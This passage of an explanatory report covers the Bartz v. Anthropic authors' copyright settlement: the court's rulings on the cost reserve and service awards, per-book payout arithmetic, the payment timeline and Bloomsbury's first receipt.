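When the judge asked in May why Class Counsel could not seek reimbursement instead, they referred her to a breakdown they had already filed, according to Authors Alliance. They told her that the money was capped at $15 million, that most of it would go to ongoing administration, and that anything unspent would return to the class. The cap limited the total, but their answer did not address her concern about who would check the bills.

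Keeping some money back makes sense because once JND has paid out the whole fund, it cannot realistically ask hundreds of thousands of authors and publishers to return $40 each. But Anthropic still owed $450 million, so the court could have taken many of the later costs out of that instalment and left more for class members' first payment.

Martínez-Olguín granted the full reserve but ruled that nobody could draw on it without her approval. Each request must include:

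- a detailed breakdown of costs already incurred
- the reason for each cost and its purpose
- a statement that the costs were reasonable, supported by comparable cases or by declarations

The reserve therefore works much like the reimbursement she had asked about. The money is available when a bill arrives, but Class Counsel cannot withdraw it based on an estimate. In September they told her they would file a separate motion for payments from the reserve.

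She found the expected administration costs reasonable by comparing them with those in the health insurer Anthem's data breach settlement, where administration cost $23 million, or 20 per cent of a $115 million fund. The reserve here is 1.2 per cent of the fund. The comparison is weak because administration costs depend more on the number of people and the difficulty of their claims than on the size of the fund. The Anthem breach affected nearly 80 million people, so administration cost about 30 cents per person. JND's $15 million comes to about $25 for each of the 594,945 people it contacted. Some of the difference is easy to justify, since JND has to establish who owns each book and how the owners share the payment. The judge can review the costs again when Class Counsel ask for the money, because they will have to supply better comparisons.

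She overruled Golomski's objection to the reserve because it did not explain what was unreasonable about the costs.

### Why the named authors got $15,000 each

A service award pays a named plaintiff for work and risk that other class members did not take on. In *Rodriguez v. West Publishing* (2009), the Ninth Circuit called such awards fairly typical but left them to the judge's discretion. A large award can create a conflict of interest, because a named plaintiff who expects far more than everyone else has less reason to reject a poor settlement. An author with one listed book and an even split with the publisher would get about $1,560 from this settlement. Class Counsel requested $50,000 for each named plaintiff, about 32 times as much.

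The awards were for Charles Graeber and for the companies through which Andrea Bartz and Kirk Wallace Johnson hold their rights. When the judge questioned the amount in May, Class Counsel cited the case's visibility, the authors' work and the lack of objections.

The named authors had answered extensive requests for evidence, given depositions and travelled to San Francisco for several hearings. They helped negotiate the settlement, including the plan for dividing payments. They also edited the notice and the claim form and explained the settlement to other authors. Martínez-Olguín found that they had treated their responsibilities to the class "as their jobs".

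She nevertheless called $50,000 unreasonable. She contrasted the case with the high-tech employees' settlement, in which Judge Koh had approved awards of $80,000 and $120,000 to plaintiffs who risked retaliation at work for suing technology companies over their pay. Class Counsel had not shown that Bartz, Graeber or Johnson faced anything similar. None of them depended on Anthropic for a job, and publicity, though sometimes unpleasant, can also help an author.

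The judge did not approve the larger sum, although no one had objected to it. One class member, Larson, had even supported $50,000 for the lead plaintiffs, while pointing out that everyone else would get only $3,000. The judge cited the absence of objections as a reason to grant the reduced award.

The judge did not explain how she arrived at $15,000 for each author. Judges in the district have often treated $5,000 as a reasonable award, so the authors received more than usual. She also did not state how many hours they worked. If each worked 200 hours, the award would come to $75 an hour, while the lawyers' reported rates started at $550 an hour before the multiplier. Paying the authors the full $50,000 each would have cost the class another $105,000, or about 24 cents a book.

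### What was left for each book

The July order used the 16 April count of 440,490 claimed works. The table divides what is left of the $1.5 billion after deductions among those works, excluding interest. The first column assumes that Class Counsel's other requests were the same when they asked for a 20 per cent fee.

| | With the original 20% fee | As requested in May | As awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
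| Lawyers' fee | $300,000,000 | $187,500,000 | $101,561,111 |
| Past expenses | $2,975,197 | $2,975,197 | $2,635,197 |
| Cost reserve | $18,220,000 | $18,220,000 | $18,220,000 |
| Service awards | $150,000 | $150,000 | $45,000 |
| **Total deductions** | **$321,345,197** | **$208,845,197** | **$122,461,308** |
| **Left for each of 440,490 books** | **$2,676** | **$2,931** | **$3,127** |
| **Left for each of 449,731 books** | **$2,621** | **$2,871** | **$3,063** |

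The judge's cuts were worth about $196 a book, or $98 to an author who shares equally with a publisher. The cut to the fee accounted for $195 of the $196.

The last row uses the final number of claimed works, which Class Counsel reported on 2 September. The owners of another 9,241 claimed books shared the same fund, which reduced each payment by about $64. JND had also received a small number of late requests to claim, which Class Counsel planned to submit to the judge. Accepting one more book would reduce each payment by less than a cent.

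Unclaimed books offset most of the deductions. The $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 for each of the 482,460 listed works, or $3,335 for each of the 449,731 that someone claimed. Deductions of $272 per claimed work reduce the second figure to $3,063, which is $46 less than the first. Writer Beware had warned in July that, with so many claims, the fee cut would raise payments only modestly above $3,000.

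### When the settlement took effect

Class members could not be paid until the Effective Date, which the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* sets at one business day after the deadline for appeals. That deadline was 19 August, so the settlement took effect on 20 August, according to *The Bartz settlement is in the books* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

Under the agreement, appeals that are only about fees or awards do not delay the settlement, so the unpaid law firms' appeals did not hold it up. This exception is sensible because such an appeal can change how much of the fund goes to lawyers but cannot revive the authors' claims or return Anthropic's money.

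JND's 28 days for sending payments would have ended on 17 September, but Class Counsel chose a later date, as the agreement allowed. They first promised payment by 15 November, after claimants had checked their shares. According to PayAuthors, the two sides told the judge in a joint filing on 23 October that they now expected payments to go out in the week of 23 November.

The Independent Publishers Guild's *Anthropic settlement Timeline* had assumed approval on 23 April and payment on 11 June. Payment in the week of 23 November was about five and a half months later than planned. The judge ruled 88 days after the assumed approval date, and the period between approval and payment grew from 49 days to 126. The fund earned interest for class members during the delay.

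### Why the first payment was about 70 per cent

Anthropic had paid three of its four instalments by 19 August, totalling $1.05 billion, or 70 per cent of the settlement. Class Counsel expected the account to hold about $1.083 billion by mid-November, including interest. From this they subtracted 70 per cent of their fee and all of the expenses, service awards and reserve, which left $991 million, or $2,203.56 for each claimed book.

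| | First payment | Last payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's instalments | $1,050,000,000 | $450,000,000 | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fee | $71,092,778 | $30,468,333 | $101,561,111 |
| Expenses, service awards and reserve | $20,900,197 | none | $20,900,197 |
| Left for each book, without interest | $2,130 | $933 | $3,063 |
| Interest for each book | $73 | not yet known | |
| **Payment for each book** | **$2,204** | **$933 plus interest** | **$3,136 plus interest on the last instalment** |

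A week before the money was due, the Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explained to authors that this was only part of the total.

Anthropic owes interest on the last $450 million from preliminary approval in September 2025, at the three-month US Treasury bill rate. If that rate averaged 4 per cent, fifteen months of interest would add about $50 a book and bring the total to nearly $3,190. Class members could also get back whatever is left of the reserve, up to about $40 a book. The total could fall if the firms appealing over fees win money from the fund.

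The last instalment, of $450 million, should arrive well before September 2027, because Anthropic's stock market flotation was large enough to bring it forward. Anthropic (2026) announced that the flotation closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion, which matches the number of shares before the underwriters bought another 147 million. Those extra shares alone brought in $12.2 billion, more than the $10 billion that the agreement requires for early payment. The instalment is therefore due within 30 days of the closing, by about 20 December 2026.

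The earlier date also gives authors whose publishers filed claims without them more time to cash the last part of their share before the January 2028 cut-off.

### Whether the money arrived

On 27 November the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website still listed the first payments as expected that week. A day later, Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the payments had started to reach authors.

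Better evidence came from Bloomsbury, a publisher listed on the London Stock Exchange. On 7 December it announced that it had received a first payment of £7.2 million (Ingham, 2026, *Bloomsbury receives £7.2m first payout from Anthropic settlement*). This confirms that JND had begun paying, but doesn't show how many authors had received their money.

Bloomsbury also received less than its number of books would suggest. EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026) converted the payment to $9.3 million. Bloomsbury had told investors in its July announcement, *$1.5bn Anthropic Settlement Approved*, to expect an equal split with authors. Half of $2,203.56 for each of its 14,087 listed titles would have been $15.5 million, so it received about 60 per cent of that.

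Disputed books probably explain part of the gap, since JND left them out of the first round. Some titles may also have had no valid claim, or their rights may have gone back to the authors. Bloomsbury did not give the amount or date of any further payment.
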